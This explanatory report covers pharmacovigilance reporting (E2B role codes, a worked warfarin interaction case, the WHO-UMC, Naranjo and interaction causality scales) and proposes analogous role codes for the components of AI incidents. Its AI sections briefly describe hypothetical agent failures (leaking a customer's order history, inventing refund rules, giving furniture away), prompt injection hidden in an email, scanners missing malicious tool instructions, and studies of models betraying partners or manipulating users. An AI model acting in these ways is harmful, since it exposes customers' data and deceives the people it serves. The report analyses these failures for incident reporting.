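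The reports that companies send in have changed more, and later in the year. The FDA adopted E2B(R3) in 2014 and began accepting reports on marketed drugs in that format in January 2024. It planned to finish the changeover in spring 2026, shortly after AEMS opened, but in an April notice, *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), it moved the deadline to 1 October. Companies could use the older format, E2B(R2), until then. The FDA has required E2B(R3) for reports from commercial drug trials since 1 April. Companies that can't produce the format may type their reports into a web form instead, and the deadline doesn't apply to them.

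The most visible differences between the formats have little to do with roles. In the new one, for example, the sender judges how serious each reaction was, where the old one had a single judgment for the whole case. But the role field has changed as well, as an FDA sheet for converting old reports shows:

| Role | E2B(R3) | E2B(R2), in the FDA's sheet | Public files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 1 | 1 | PS or SS |
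| Concomitant | 2 | 3 | C |
| Interacting | 3 | 2 | I |
| Drug not administered | 4 | No code | No code |
| Similar device | 4, plus an American field | 4 | No code |

The old American list had no code for a drug that the patient didn't take. It used 4 for a "similar device", a role used in reports on products that combine a drug with a device, such as a prefilled syringe. E2B(R3) has no such role, but its role field is compulsory, so the sheet's instructions are to enter "drug not administered" (code 4) and mark the device in a separate American field. In American data, code 4 can therefore mean that a trial participant hadn't started the drug, that a pharmacist handed over the wrong one, or that the entry is a similar device. Analysts have to check the extra field to identify the devices.

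The sheet also lists 2 as interacting and 3 as concomitant, the reverse of the current order. This is probably a slip, because the sheet gives an instruction for converting code 4 but none for codes 2 and 3, which would also need one if their meanings had changed places. If a programmer took the list literally and swapped the two digits, every interacting drug in the old reports would become concomitant and vice versa. The error would be easy to notice, because there are more than a hundred times as many concomitant drugs as interacting ones.

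### A patient on warfarin

An invented case illustrates most of the rules. A 72-year-old man has taken warfarin, which slows clotting, for six years because of an irregular heartbeat. He uses eye drops for glaucoma every evening, and he took ibuprofen for a sore knee until a month ago. His doctor prescribes clarithromycin for a chest infection, and on the fifth day of the course he has a nosebleed that won't stop. At the hospital, a blood test shows that his blood is clotting far too slowly. The doctor there gives him vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin. She suspects that the clarithromycin strengthened the warfarin's effect, and she reports the case.

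| Product | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 3, interacting | The doctor suspects that it caused the bleeding in combination with clarithromycin |
| Clarithromycin | 3, interacting | The doctor suspects that it strengthened the warfarin |
| Eye drops | 2, concomitant | He was using them when the bleeding began, and nobody suspects them |
| Ibuprofen | None (past drug history) | He had stopped taking it, and nobody suspects it |
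| Vitamin K | None (written account) | He received it as treatment for the bleeding |

The report lists two events, the nosebleed and a drug interaction. The two interacting drugs count as suspects, so the report meets ICH's minimum even though no product is coded 1.

Warfarin and clarithromycin get the same code, though they contribute to the bleeding in different ways. Bleeding is the main risk of warfarin. Clarithromycin has little direct effect on clotting, but it can slow the breakdown of warfarin, as it does with simvastatin. The man had taken warfarin for six years without trouble and bled within a week of starting the antibiotic. This timing is a good reason to suspect the combination, though the infection may also have contributed, since people who are ill and eating badly can become more sensitive to warfarin.

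The eye drops are on the list because he was using them. It doesn't matter that they go in his eyes or have no obvious connection with a nosebleed.

Ibuprofen also makes bleeding more likely, but the doctor did not suspect it because its effect on clotting wears off soon after the last tablet, which he had taken a month earlier. She might have suspected it if he had come in with a bleeding stomach ulcer. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, and one could have formed while he was taking it and begun to bleed only when his blood stopped clotting properly. If she had named ibuprofen as a suspect, it would have moved from past drug history to the drug section with code 1, even though he had stopped taking it.

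Vitamin K is outside the drug section because it was the treatment. Injected vitamin K can, in rare cases, cause a severe allergic reaction. If that had happened here, vitamin K would need its own block as a suspect in the same report as the two interacting drugs, and the sender would need the fields that link drugs to reactions to show that nobody suspected vitamin K of causing the nosebleed.

In the American public files, the eye drops would be coded C (concomitant), and the ibuprofen and vitamin K wouldn't be listed among the drugs. The warfarin and clarithromycin should both be coded I (interacting), unless one of them is listed as the primary suspect.

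If the hospital doctor had not suspected the antibiotic, the report would code warfarin as 1 and clarithromycin as 2, and would list the nosebleed as the only event. It would also be valid, but a search for interactions by role code would miss it.

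## Judging each drug's part in a single case

The hospital doctor coded the man's warfarin and clarithromycin as interacting because she suspected the two drugs together had made him bleed. The code records her suspicion but not her reasons. To judge how good those reasons are, the drug company or the regulator has to look at the timing, what happened when he stopped the drugs, and what else could have caused the bleeding.

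Suppose the doctor stopped both drugs when the patient arrived, as well as giving him vitamin K. Three days later the bleeding had ended and a second blood test was normal.

### Timing and other causes

A drug can't cause a reaction that began before the patient took it, and the delay before the reaction has to be plausible for that drug. The man had taken warfarin for six years without problems, so it's unlikely that his usual dose was too high all along, and an assessor would look for a recent change.

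The interval fields in an E2B(R3) report are useful even when the sender gives the dose dates, because some reactions, such as a severe allergy to an injection, begin within minutes.

Other possible causes have no field of their own, so an assessor has to put together information from several parts of the report. The patient's illnesses go in the medical history, and other medicines have their own drug blocks. The test results section includes tests that rule something out, such as a test for viral hepatitis in a patient whose liver trouble might come from a drug. The reporter and the sender can each add comments.

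A published case of a patient on warfarin shows how one drug's part can be judged. Doctors monitor such patients with the INR, a measure of clotting time in which a higher number means slower clotting. The patient's INR had stayed between 2 and 3 for two years. It was 3.2 when he fell ill with COVID-19, and it rose to 7.98 during treatment with several drugs, including the antiviral azvudine. *Elevated INR in a COVID-19 patient after concomitant administration of azvudine* (2023) considers other explanations. The two stable years suggested that he took his tablets properly, his diet had not changed, and his liver was normal. COVID-19 itself seemed too weak a cause, since an earlier study had found an INR of 1.01 in mild cases and 1.04 in severe ones. But if the patients in that study were not on warfarin, their results are weak evidence of what the illness does to someone who is.

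### Dechallenge and rechallenge

A dechallenge is most informative when only one thing changes. *Drug interactions with apixaban* (Fernandez, Lenoir and colleagues, 2020) collects published cases involving apixaban, a newer anticoagulant. One patient was also taking phenobarbital, an epilepsy medicine that speeds up the breakdown of some other drugs. After the patient stopped phenobarbital, the apixaban level in their blood rose fourfold, from 89 to 361 nanograms per millilitre.

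In another case the suspect was carbamazepine, which has a similar effect, but the apixaban level was still lower than expected after the patient stopped taking carbamazepine. This is evidence against the interaction, though perhaps weak evidence, because carbamazepine makes the body produce extra enzyme that takes time to disappear. An early test could therefore show a low level even if the interaction was real.

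Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. If a reaction fades when the patient stops a drug and returns when she restarts it, coincidence is a poor explanation. But a rechallenge is rarely ethical, according to WHO-UMC, the name under which the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, publish their guidance. In the man's case it would mean giving clarithromycin again to someone on warfarin, and the next bleed might be in his brain. (Rerunning an AI system rarely carries a risk of this kind.)

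Most rechallenges therefore happen by accident or because the patient needs the drug. This man needs an anticoagulant, so he will probably restart warfarin without the antibiotic. If he then has no more trouble, the doctor's suspicion will look more likely, because warfarin alone was harmless before and after. But his chest infection will also have gone, and because it came and went with the antibiotic, his history can't show which of the two contributed.

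The rechallenge field in E2B(R3) has four values: the reaction came back, it did not come back, the outcome is unknown, or nobody gave the drug again. A sender who doesn't know whether the patient took the drug again omits the field, so a missing field does not mean there was no rechallenge.

### When the patient stops both drugs

If the man bled only because he was taking both drugs, stopping either one would have been enough. A doctor who stopped only the warfarin would have seen him recover and might have decided that the clarithromycin had nothing to do with the bleeding. The informative test would have been to stop the clarithromycin and keep the warfarin dose the same. Recovery would then have pointed to the clarithromycin, or to the infection clearing up.

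The doctor stopped both drugs, so the patient's recovery fits every explanation in which warfarin played a part: too much warfarin, warfarin with clarithromycin, or warfarin with an infection. The vitamin K weakens the evidence further because it restores clotting no matter what strengthened the warfarin's effect.

An E2B(R3) report can make the evidence against each drug look stronger than it is. In this report, warfarin and clarithromycin are both "withdrawn", and the nosebleed is "recovered". An analyst who checks one drug at a time will find two positive dechallenges, but the patient stopped both drugs together, so there was only one test. If the patient had stopped them a week apart, the dates might have helped separate their effects.

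### The grid of drugs and reactions

The fields that link each drug to each reaction form a grid, and the sender can use it to record judgments about cause. Each judgment has a source (who made it), a method and a result, and one pairing of a drug with a reaction can hold several. In an example from ICH, a patient has taken one suspect drug and had three events. The reporter gives an opinion on two of them, and the company assesses all three with two methods:

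| Event | Reporter's overall impression | Company, using an algorithm | Company, using a Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related | Possibly related | 0.76 |
| 2 | Not related | Possibly related | 0.48 |
| 3 | No opinion | Unlikely related | 0.22 |

Here, an algorithm is a fixed set of questions, and a Bayesian method calculates a probability from prior knowledge and the facts of the case. The reporter and the company disagree about event 2, and both views stay in the report.

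ICH doesn't prescribe a method or vocabulary for the grid, and its guide makes all three fields optional free text of up to 60 characters. So one company's "possible" may not mean the same as another's. If a patient or doctor reports an event without giving a view of the cause, the reporter's part of the grid normally stays empty.

The larger gap for drug interactions is that the grid has no row for a pair of drugs. The hospital doctor thinks warfarin and clarithromycin caused the nosebleed together, but the sender can record only a separate judgment on each drug. The sender could enter the same result for both and explain the interaction in the comments.

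### The WHO-UMC categories

Assessors can choose from dozens of methods. The WHO-UMC method, one of the most common, relies on the assessor's overall judgment, guided by six categories.

| Category | What the assessor needs to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other possible explanation, a recovery that fits the drug's action, a specific and recognised type of event, and a positive rechallenge if the case needs one |
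| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and a reasonable recovery after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event, or information about stopping is missing |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can complete |

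Most cases are rated "possible" or "probable", so WHO-UMC suggests starting with one of these and moving up or down. Few cases reach "certain". A headache can't be rated "certain", even if it returns on rechallenge, because headaches have too many causes.

For an interaction, the assessor judges the "actor drug", the one that changes the effect of the other, and treats the other drug as part of the patient's medical situation. Here the assessor judges what clarithromycin did to a man already on warfarin. The timing is reasonable, but the infection could also explain the slow clotting, and the doctor stopped both drugs, so the case is rated "possible".

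This approach works well when a patient has taken one drug for years and then adds another. It is harder to apply to two sedatives that a patient started on the same day, because it is not obvious which one acted on the other.

Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of drug-drug interactions between psychiatric drugs*, applied the WHO criteria to drug pairs on a larger scale, using the same German reports as the earlier study of psychiatric and other medicines. They read 1,342 reports that listed two psychiatric drugs that can interact. In 206 of them, about 15%, they judged that an interaction had occurred and was at least a possible cause. In the other 1,136, they could not confirm an interaction.

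### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) replaced the overall judgment with ten questions and a score. Totals range from −4 to 13. A reaction is rated definite at 9 or more, probable at 5 to 8, possible at 1 to 4, and doubtful at 0 or less. The table gives the scores from the reference copy *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* and applies them to each of the man's two drugs. "Don't know" always scores 0.

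| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Warfarin | Clarithromycin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping it or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
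| 5. Could something else have caused the event on its own? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 6. Did the event return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
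| **Total** | | | **7, probable** | **3, possible** |

The two drugs differ on questions 1 and 5. Bleeding is a well-documented effect of warfarin, but an assessor who takes question 1 literally will find no conclusive reports of clarithromycin causing such bleeding by itself. On question 5, warfarin can slow clotting on its own, so it counts as an alternative cause when the assessor scores clarithromycin. Clarithromycin can't slow clotting without warfarin, and a chest infection normally can't either, so there is no alternative cause when the assessor scores warfarin.

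Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each drug when a patient takes several, and regarding the one with the highest score as the most likely cause. In this case that is warfarin, which the man had taken safely for six years. Warfarin did make him bleed, but a doctor who acted on this result might take him off it and never warn him about the antibiotic.

The scale also gives points to drugs that played no part in the event. The man's eye drops score 2 because he used them before the nosebleed and 1 because a blood test confirmed the event, and they lose 1 because warfarin is an alternative cause. Their total of 2 makes them a "possible" cause. Assessors normally score only drugs that somebody suspects, so most reports don't include such results.

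The scale could even treat evidence for an interaction as evidence against it. If the man restarts warfarin alone and doesn't bleed, the answer to question 4 for warfarin becomes "no", and its score falls from 7 to 6. But if the bleeding required both drugs, the doctor would expect him not to bleed on warfarin alone.

Naranjo and colleagues wrote that in a suspected interaction the assessor should judge the interacting drugs and not one particular drug, but they didn't reword the questions. If an assessor scores warfarin and clarithromycin together, questions 1, 2, 3 and 10 give 5 points. The total is then 4 (possible) if the infection counts as another cause, 7 (probable) if it doesn't, and 5 (probable) if the assessor doesn't know.

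Doctors have used the scale for interactions anyway. Jackevicius and Ton (2009), in *Enhanced Interaction between Warfarin and High-Dose Ketoconazole*, describe a 59-year-old man on warfarin who began taking ketoconazole and hydrocortisone for prostate cancer. His doctors had already lowered his warfarin dose by 35%, but his INR still rose from 2.62 to 3.82 in nine days. It came back into range within two weeks, after a total dose reduction of 43%. Ketoconazole was rated "probable" on the Naranjo scale. But the INR fell after a cut in warfarin, which shows that the warfarin dose had become too high but doesn't show which new drug was responsible. Ketoconazole is still the most likely explanation because it blocks the breakdown of warfarin, but the scale has no question about how one drug affects another.

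### The Drug Interaction Probability Scale

Horn, Hansten and Chan (2007), in *Proposal for a New Tool to Evaluate Drug Interaction Cases*, adapted the Naranjo scale to pairs of drugs. They objected that some of Naranjo's questions don't apply to interactions and that others don't specify which drug they concern. Their version distinguishes the object drug, whose effect changes (here warfarin), from the precipitant drug, which causes the change (here clarithromycin).

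Wong gives the scale and its scores in *Pharmacoeconomics & Safe Medication Use*. A total above 8 means the interaction is a highly probable cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 2 to 4 a possible one, and below 2 a doubtful one. An answer of "unknown" or "not applicable" scores 0.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | The man's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there credible earlier reports of this interaction in people? | +1 | −1 | Yes, +1 |
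| 2. Does it fit what is known of the precipitant drug? | +1 | −1 | Yes, +1 |
| 3. Does it fit what is known of the object drug? | +1 | −1 | Yes, +1 |
| 4. Is the timing reasonable for this interaction? | +1 | −1 | Yes, +1 |
| 5. Did it end when the patient stopped the precipitant and kept taking the object drug unchanged? | +1 | −2 | Not applicable, 0 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took the precipitant again while still on the object drug? | +2 | −1 | Skipped, 0 |
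| 7. Are there reasonable alternative causes? | −1 | +1 | Yes, −1 |
| 8. Was the level of the object drug in the blood consistent with the interaction? | +1 | 0 | Not measured, 0 |
| 9. Does other objective evidence show the effect on the object drug? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| 10. Did the interaction follow the dose of the precipitant? | +1 | −1 | Not applicable, 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4, possible** |

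Questions 2 and 3 cover what the Naranjo scale leaves out. Clarithromycin can slow the breakdown of some drugs, and warfarin's effect grows when its breakdown slows. Warfarin no longer counts against clarithromycin, because question 7 concerns alternatives to the interaction. The infection does count as an alternative, since it may have strengthened warfarin's effect. An assessor who thought the infection too mild to matter would answer "no" to question 7, which would raise the total to 6 (probable).

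Question 5 is stricter than its Naranjo equivalent. Clarithromycin scored a point on the Naranjo scale because the man got better after stopping it, but it scores nothing here because he stopped warfarin at the same time. If he had recovered while staying on the same dose of warfarin, the total would be 5 and the interaction would be rated probable, but few doctors would keep giving warfarin to a man with a persistent nosebleed. Without points from questions 5 and 6, the highest possible total is 8, so no case in which the doctor stops both drugs at once can reach "highly probable".

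The scale also requires more of the assessor. *Know what questions to ask to assess drug interaction* (2007), a newsletter article for clinicians, reports the view of Horn and his colleagues that using the scale properly often requires careful investigation of both drugs, including how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes them. A pharmacist can look this up, but a patient who reports her own reaction probably can't.

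Relying on existing knowledge makes new interactions hard to recognise. *Supratherapeutic International Normalized Ratio in a Patient on Warfarin* (2024) describes a raised INR in a patient who had started brexpiprazole, an antipsychotic. The suggested mechanism is that brexpiprazole pushed warfarin off the blood protein that carries it, leaving more warfarin free to act. If nobody has reported an interaction before and its mechanism is a guess, question 1 subtracts a point and questions 2 and 3 add nothing, so the total can't exceed 7 even with perfect answers to the rest. WHO-UMC gives previous knowledge less weight, because drug monitoring exists largely to find unknown reactions.

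One way to deal with question 7 is to choose cases with few alternative causes. *Interactions between Natural Health Products and Oral Anticoagulants* covers Italian reports about patients who took warfarin or a similar drug together with a herbal product. The study used a version of the interaction scale adapted to warfarin and supplements. It included only patients whose INR had been stable, with at least three readings in range just before the event. It excluded those who had been ill, as the man with the chest infection had, or had changed their intake of vitamin K. That left 12 reports from eight years.

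### How far assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested whether their scale made assessors more consistent. Two physicians and four pharmacists independently judged 63 cases, chosen at random from 335 that five medical journals had published in 1978. They first used only the usual definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with the scale, in a different order, and they repeated this about four months after that.

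With the definitions alone, any two of them chose the same category in 41% to 57% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range.) With the scale, the figure was 83% to 92%. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two assessors agree only as often as would be expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on half the cases and chance alone would give 30%, kappa is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. In the study, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 without the scale and from 0.69 to 0.86 with it. The improvement lasted until the final round, and three hospital physicians who used the scale on 28 new cases also agreed well.

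This is a large improvement, but it probably somewhat overstates how well the scale works on ordinary reports, because journals tend to publish well-documented cases, whereas a patient's phone call to a drug company may leave half the questions unanswered. The study also gives no separate figures for interactions. Question 5, on alternative causes, produced the most disagreement, and the pharmacists were more likely to answer "don't know". That question is especially hard in an interaction, as the three defensible totals for warfarin and clarithromycin show.

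Assessors can also agree and all be wrong, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged. No test can establish for certain which events a drug caused, so they compared their assessors with a panel of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper. The two groups agreed in 79% to 84% of cases.

WHO-UMC says that standard methods, including its own, can reduce disagreement and sort cases by likelihood, but that no method has been shown to measure that likelihood precisely and none can work out how much a drug contributed. So the man's Naranjo scores of 7 and 3 do not mean that warfarin caused 70% of the harm.

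## Role codes for the parts of an AI system

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that assigns a role to each component of an AI system, as a drug report does for each product. A few proposals include parts of such a scheme.

### The nearest published schemes

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, come closest. Their template for AI incident reports has a block for each AI system that may have contributed, and the reporter marks each one as the "main contributing system" or an "other contributing system". This ranks the suspects, which the role field in a drug report can't do. But each block describes a whole system, including the model's name and version, so the furniture shop's agent would get a single block for all six components. The template also has no role for a system that was running at the time but that nobody suspects.

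The reporter records causes in another part of the template by ticking any of nine boxes, including "data issue", "system issue", "user behaviour" and "unknown". Someone at the shop might tick "data issue" for the fine-tuning and "system issue" for the email tool, but would have to explain in free text that the leak wouldn't have happened without both.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which concerns insurance for losses involving AI, suggests a table of public incidents with a column for "system layers", such as prompt, model, memory and tool, but the column has no code for what each layer did. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses a language model to read incident descriptions and rate whether AI's use in a particular job task was the main source of the incident, a partial source, or present with an unclear effect. These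 ratings apply to tasks, so they can't separate the model's role from the prompt's.

Standards bodies are working on common formats too. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines a record with thirty fields, including the product, its developer, a link to the model and whether several systems were involved. No field name refers to a component's role. A presentation on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, describes a working draft, ISO/IEC 25870, that would set the minimum contents of an AI incident report. Anyone who wants component roles in official forms could propose them there.

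This report therefore adapts the codes below from the drug rules. No regulator or company uses them, and nobody has tested whether two people would apply them the same way.

### Four codes for components

A report would list every component that was active when the misbehavior occurred, whoever controls it. Each component would have one of four codes.

A component is *suspect* if the reporter thinks it contributed to the misbehavior. As with drugs, a hunch is enough and there can be several suspects. A doctor who suspects a drug compares the patient with how she would have been without it. Most AI components can't be left out, so the reporter has to compare the component with something that could have been there instead, such as last month's system prompt or the old email tool. If the reporter compared each component with its absence, everything would be suspect, since the shop's agent couldn't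 have emailed anybody without a model, a scaffold and a customer.

A *concomitant* component was active and nobody suspects it. As in a drug report, this doesn't mean that anyone has examined it.

Components are *interacting* if the reporter thinks they caused the misbehavior in combination, and they also count as suspects. This code needs a stricter test than its drug equivalent because the components of one system always work together. A tool does nothing until a model calls it, so a loose definition would make every incident an interaction. A workable test is whether an ordinary replacement for either component would probably have prevented the misbehavior. The shop's leak meets this test because either the old email tool or a model without the fine-tuning would have prevented it. A letter after the code could show which components interacted with each other, which the drug code can't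 do. The fine-tuning and the email tool would both be "interacting, A", and a separate interacting pair in the same report would be "interacting, B".

A safeguard that was meant to be active but wasn't is coded *absent though intended*. Suppose the shop had a filter that removed order histories from emails to third parties, and somebody switched it off to test the new email tool and forgot to switch it back on. The filter would get this code. The reporter would need evidence of the intention from before the event, such as a settings file or a written policy. Otherwise reporters could list every safeguard anyone thought of afterwards. If the filter had been on but missed the order history, it would be coded suspect. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a security scanner that checks an agent's tools for malicious instructions and overlooks some of them.

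This code changes most when applied to AI systems instead of medicine, because a missing filter may be the best explanation of what happened, unlike a trial drug that the patient hasn't started. The entry should therefore also record whether the reporter thinks the absence contributed. The code could extend to a tool that was unavailable when the agent needed it, such as an order lookup blocked by a limit on requests.

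### A codebook

Some of the codebook's identifiers come from the proposals by Ezell and colleagues and by Sidhu and colleagues. Others come from *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a classification of AI security incidents with entries for the full system prompt, any existing model from which the weights derive, and how they were adapted.

| Component | Identifier to record | Suspect if the reporter thinks that | Only concomitant if |
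|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, name, exact version | Another model in its place would have been less likely to misbehave | Comparable models would probably have done the same, or nobody has reason to doubt it |
| Fine-tuning | Parent model, who trained it, date, data, method | The misbehavior copies something in the training data, or began with the fine-tuned version | The parent model did the same, or the training has no apparent connection |
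| System prompt | Full text or a reference to a stored copy, date of last change | An instruction called for the misbehavior or left out something the agent needed | The agent followed it as the deployer intended |
| Scaffold | Version of the code and of any framework under it | It dropped, altered or misdirected information | It passed everything on as designed |
| Tool | Name, version, operator, actions it allows | It allowed too much, failed, or brought in false or hostile text | It did what the agent asked, within limits that suited the task |
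| User input | Redacted text, and whether it was ordinary, mistaken or hostile | A mistake or an attack in it contributed | It was an ordinary request that the product should handle |
| Safeguard, wherever it sits | Name, version, whether it was on | It was on and missed something it was built to catch | It was on, and the misbehavior was outside its purpose |

A safeguard is usually part of the scaffold, not really a seventh component. It has its own row because one of the codes exists mainly for it.

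Under these rules, the shop would code the fine-tuning and the new email tool as interacting, and the base model, system prompt, scaffold, order database and customer's message as concomitant.

Many reporters won't know which version of a component was running. Sidhu and colleagues have reporters mark some answers, such as dates and the number of people affected, as known, estimated or unknown. The same marks would work for identifiers. A customer could report an email tool with its name and version marked unknown, and the shop could fill them in later.

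### The base model is always present

The man on warfarin had gone six years without clarithromycin, but the shop's agent has never run without a base model. No leak could have happened without one, so a reporter can only judge the base model by comparing it with another.

If the shop has just changed models, the obvious comparison is with the previous one. Complaints that begin the day after an upgrade are like a rash that begins the day after starting a new tablet. If the shop hasn't changed models, the comparison has to be with a model it could realistically have chosen instead. The entry should name the comparison because the result depends on it, for instance "suspect, compared with the previous version".

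In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses in every round to cooperate or to betray the other. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds when they had no special instructions. Jeong then told one copy to win and be aggressive and the other never to lose, without mentioning betrayal, and cooperation fell to about 20%. Among other models playing without instructions, Claude Sonnet, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated, but with Llama 3.1 8B both players cooperated in only 52.8% of rounds.

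If an agent built on Llama betrayed its partner without any instructions, the base model would be suspect compared with Mistral. When Haiku betrays its partner after being told to be aggressive, the instructions are the obvious suspect, because the same model cooperated without them. Haiku may be suspect as well, but a reporter would need to know how another model reacts to the same instructions, and Jeong compared the models without any. The experiment also had only ten matches in each condition, and no other research group has repeated it.

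Another difficulty with swapping the model is that a prompt can suit one model and not another. In a simulated economy described in *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), 95% of Mistral agents survived when they were given the persona of a citizen, but 15% survived as merchants. Haiku agents did about equally well whatever their persona. Someone who replaced Haiku with Mistral could therefore get much better or much worse results depending on a prompt that had nothing to do with the original complaint.

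A long record without trouble doesn't rule out a base model as a contributing cause either. Warfarin had such a record and was still one of the two interacting drugs. A model may have a weakness that shows only when the shop connects a new tool.

### Fine-tuning that the deployer cannot withdraw

A drug leaves the body after the patient stops taking it, but the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights remain. The shop can undo its own fine-tuning only by going back to a saved copy of the parent model, which loses everything else the model learned in that training. If the developer did the fine-tuning, the shop can't undo it and can only choose another model or version.

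The codebook treats the developer's fine-tuning as part of the base model and gives a separate entry only to fine-tuning that someone did afterwards. This rule depends on who can act on the finding. A developer reporting on its own model can list its rounds of training separately because it can change them.

One advantage of this permanence is that fine-tuning from two years ago is still active, so it always gets an entry, whereas clarithromycin could be left out in the case of the woman with aching thighs.

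Other components can still affect the system after they are removed. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on each customer between conversations. In May, under an old system prompt, it notes that a customer should always get free delivery. The shop replaces the prompt in June, and in July the agent promises that customer free delivery on a wardrobe. The old prompt caused this promise even though it was no longer in use. The drug rule for stopped products applies here too, so the old prompt gets an entry only if somebody suspects it. The notes were still active in July, and they belong with whichever tool or part of the scaffold stores them.

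### Ordinary, mistaken and hostile input

Under the drug rules, grapefruit juice gets no role code even when it interacts with a drug. An AI report could follow this precedent and give roles only to the parts that somebody built or supplied, not to user input.

That would avoid blaming customers, but it would hide attacks. If someone types instructions designed to extract other people's orders, the text is as much a cause as any tool. It is better to give user input a role and record separately whether it was ordinary, mistaken or hostile. The "User behaviour" tick box used by Sidhu and colleagues would not distinguish a typing error from an attack.

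Ordinary input should be coded as concomitant, even when it is vague. A customer-service agent should be able to handle a message like "Please sort this out with the delivery people", so if it responds by cancelling the order, the fault is somewhere in the product. Mistaken input is harder to code. A customer who mistypes her sister's address has contributed to a stranger receiving her email, so her input is suspect. If the shop had intended the agent to read new addresses back to the customer, but that step wasn't running, the step would be coded as absent though intended.

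Hostile input will usually be coded as interacting, because an attack needs a weakness to exploit. Malicious text does little to a well-defended system, and a weak filter does no harm until somebody attacks it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* asks whether an attack targeted only the model, which helps to identify the part it interacted with.

The attacker is often somebody other than the user. If a customer asks the agent to summarise her emails and one of them contains hidden instructions, her input is ordinary. The hostile text came in through the email tool, so the suspect role belongs in the tool's entry, with a note that the text was hostile. Without the note, a reader would look for a fault in the tool, which may have worked perfectly.

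### Products and their ingredients

A patient takes a cold remedy as one product, but a pharmacologist counts its three active ingredients as three drugs. AI systems have more layers. The shop's agent contains a model, which may descend from an older model, and a scaffold, which may contain somebody else's framework. The email service may use its own language model to sort messages. Ezell and colleagues point out that one system can have a model that writes replies and another that checks them. Both models need entries, and the checking model is a safeguard.

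The customer can name only the product. The shop can name its components, and the developer can go further, into the training of its own model. Their reports can all correctly describe the same event. But if the customer's report lists "furniture shop agent, suspect" and the shop's lists "email tool, interacting", an analyst who searches for the email tool will find only the shop's report.

A field that records what each entry is part of would connect the levels. The sender could list the shop's agent as the product and the other components as parts of it, and record the fine-tuned model's parent in the same way. A role would apply only at the level where the reporter assigned it. If a customer suspects the agent, her report shouldn't mark six components as suspects, because she has no opinion about any of them. An AI report should need at least one suspect, as an unprompted drug report does,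 and naming the whole product would be enough.

People looking at the same conversation may blame different levels. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative chatbot behavior, participants considered a scenario in which the chatbot's reasoning was hidden. Thirteen held the model responsible, eleven the company and two the user. A company isn't a component, and someone who blames it could mean the training, the prompt or the decision to release the product. The sender should record blame on the company as suspicion of the whole product.

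A system prompt may contain forty instructions that the shop could change one at a time, and each would need an entry if "component" were read literally. A reasonable limit is the smallest part that has its own version or supplier. The whole prompt then gets one entry, and the written account quotes the instruction in question. The report can code the prompt and the user's request as interacting if they contradict each other, but if two instructions within the prompt contradict each other, it can only code the prompt as suspect.

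### The model as the patient

A drug report could also be mapped onto an AI system by treating the model as the patient and the prompts, tools and inputs as the drugs it takes. Jeong, a physician who works in computer science, has published something close to this in *M-CARE*, a thirteen-section format for case reports on models, based on the reports that doctors write about individual patients. The model's name and instructions go under identification, where a doctor would give a patient's age and sex, and its known tendencies go under "model history", the equivalent of medical history. Jeong doesn't put prompts in a drug section, but does compare the side effects of an instruction with those of a medicine.

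The mapping is attractive partly because the model is there before and after each conversation, while prompts and inputs come and go as tablets do. A developer can also remove a prompt and watch what happens, as Jeong did with Haiku. And the same instruction can affect models differently, as a dose of simvastatin affects people differently. The simulated economy provides modest evidence of this. Jeong's formal test for an interaction between model and conditions compared models in different languages and gave a p-value of 0.039, meaning a result at least that strong would occur about one time in 25 if there were no interaction.

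A patient can't be a suspect, because the role field exists only for products. Anything peculiar to the patient goes in the medical history instead. If the model is treated as the patient, its dispositions go there too, however harmful they are. The table applies both mappings to four cases at the furniture shop.

| Case | Components as the drugs | Model as the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned agent emails the full order history to the sister | Fine-tuning and email tool interacting | Email tool suspect; habit of pasting full histories in the medical history |
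| The agent invents a refund rule under every prompt the shop tries, and another model doesn't | Base model suspect | No suspect |
| A new instruction to keep customers happy leads any model to give furniture away | System prompt suspect | System prompt suspect |
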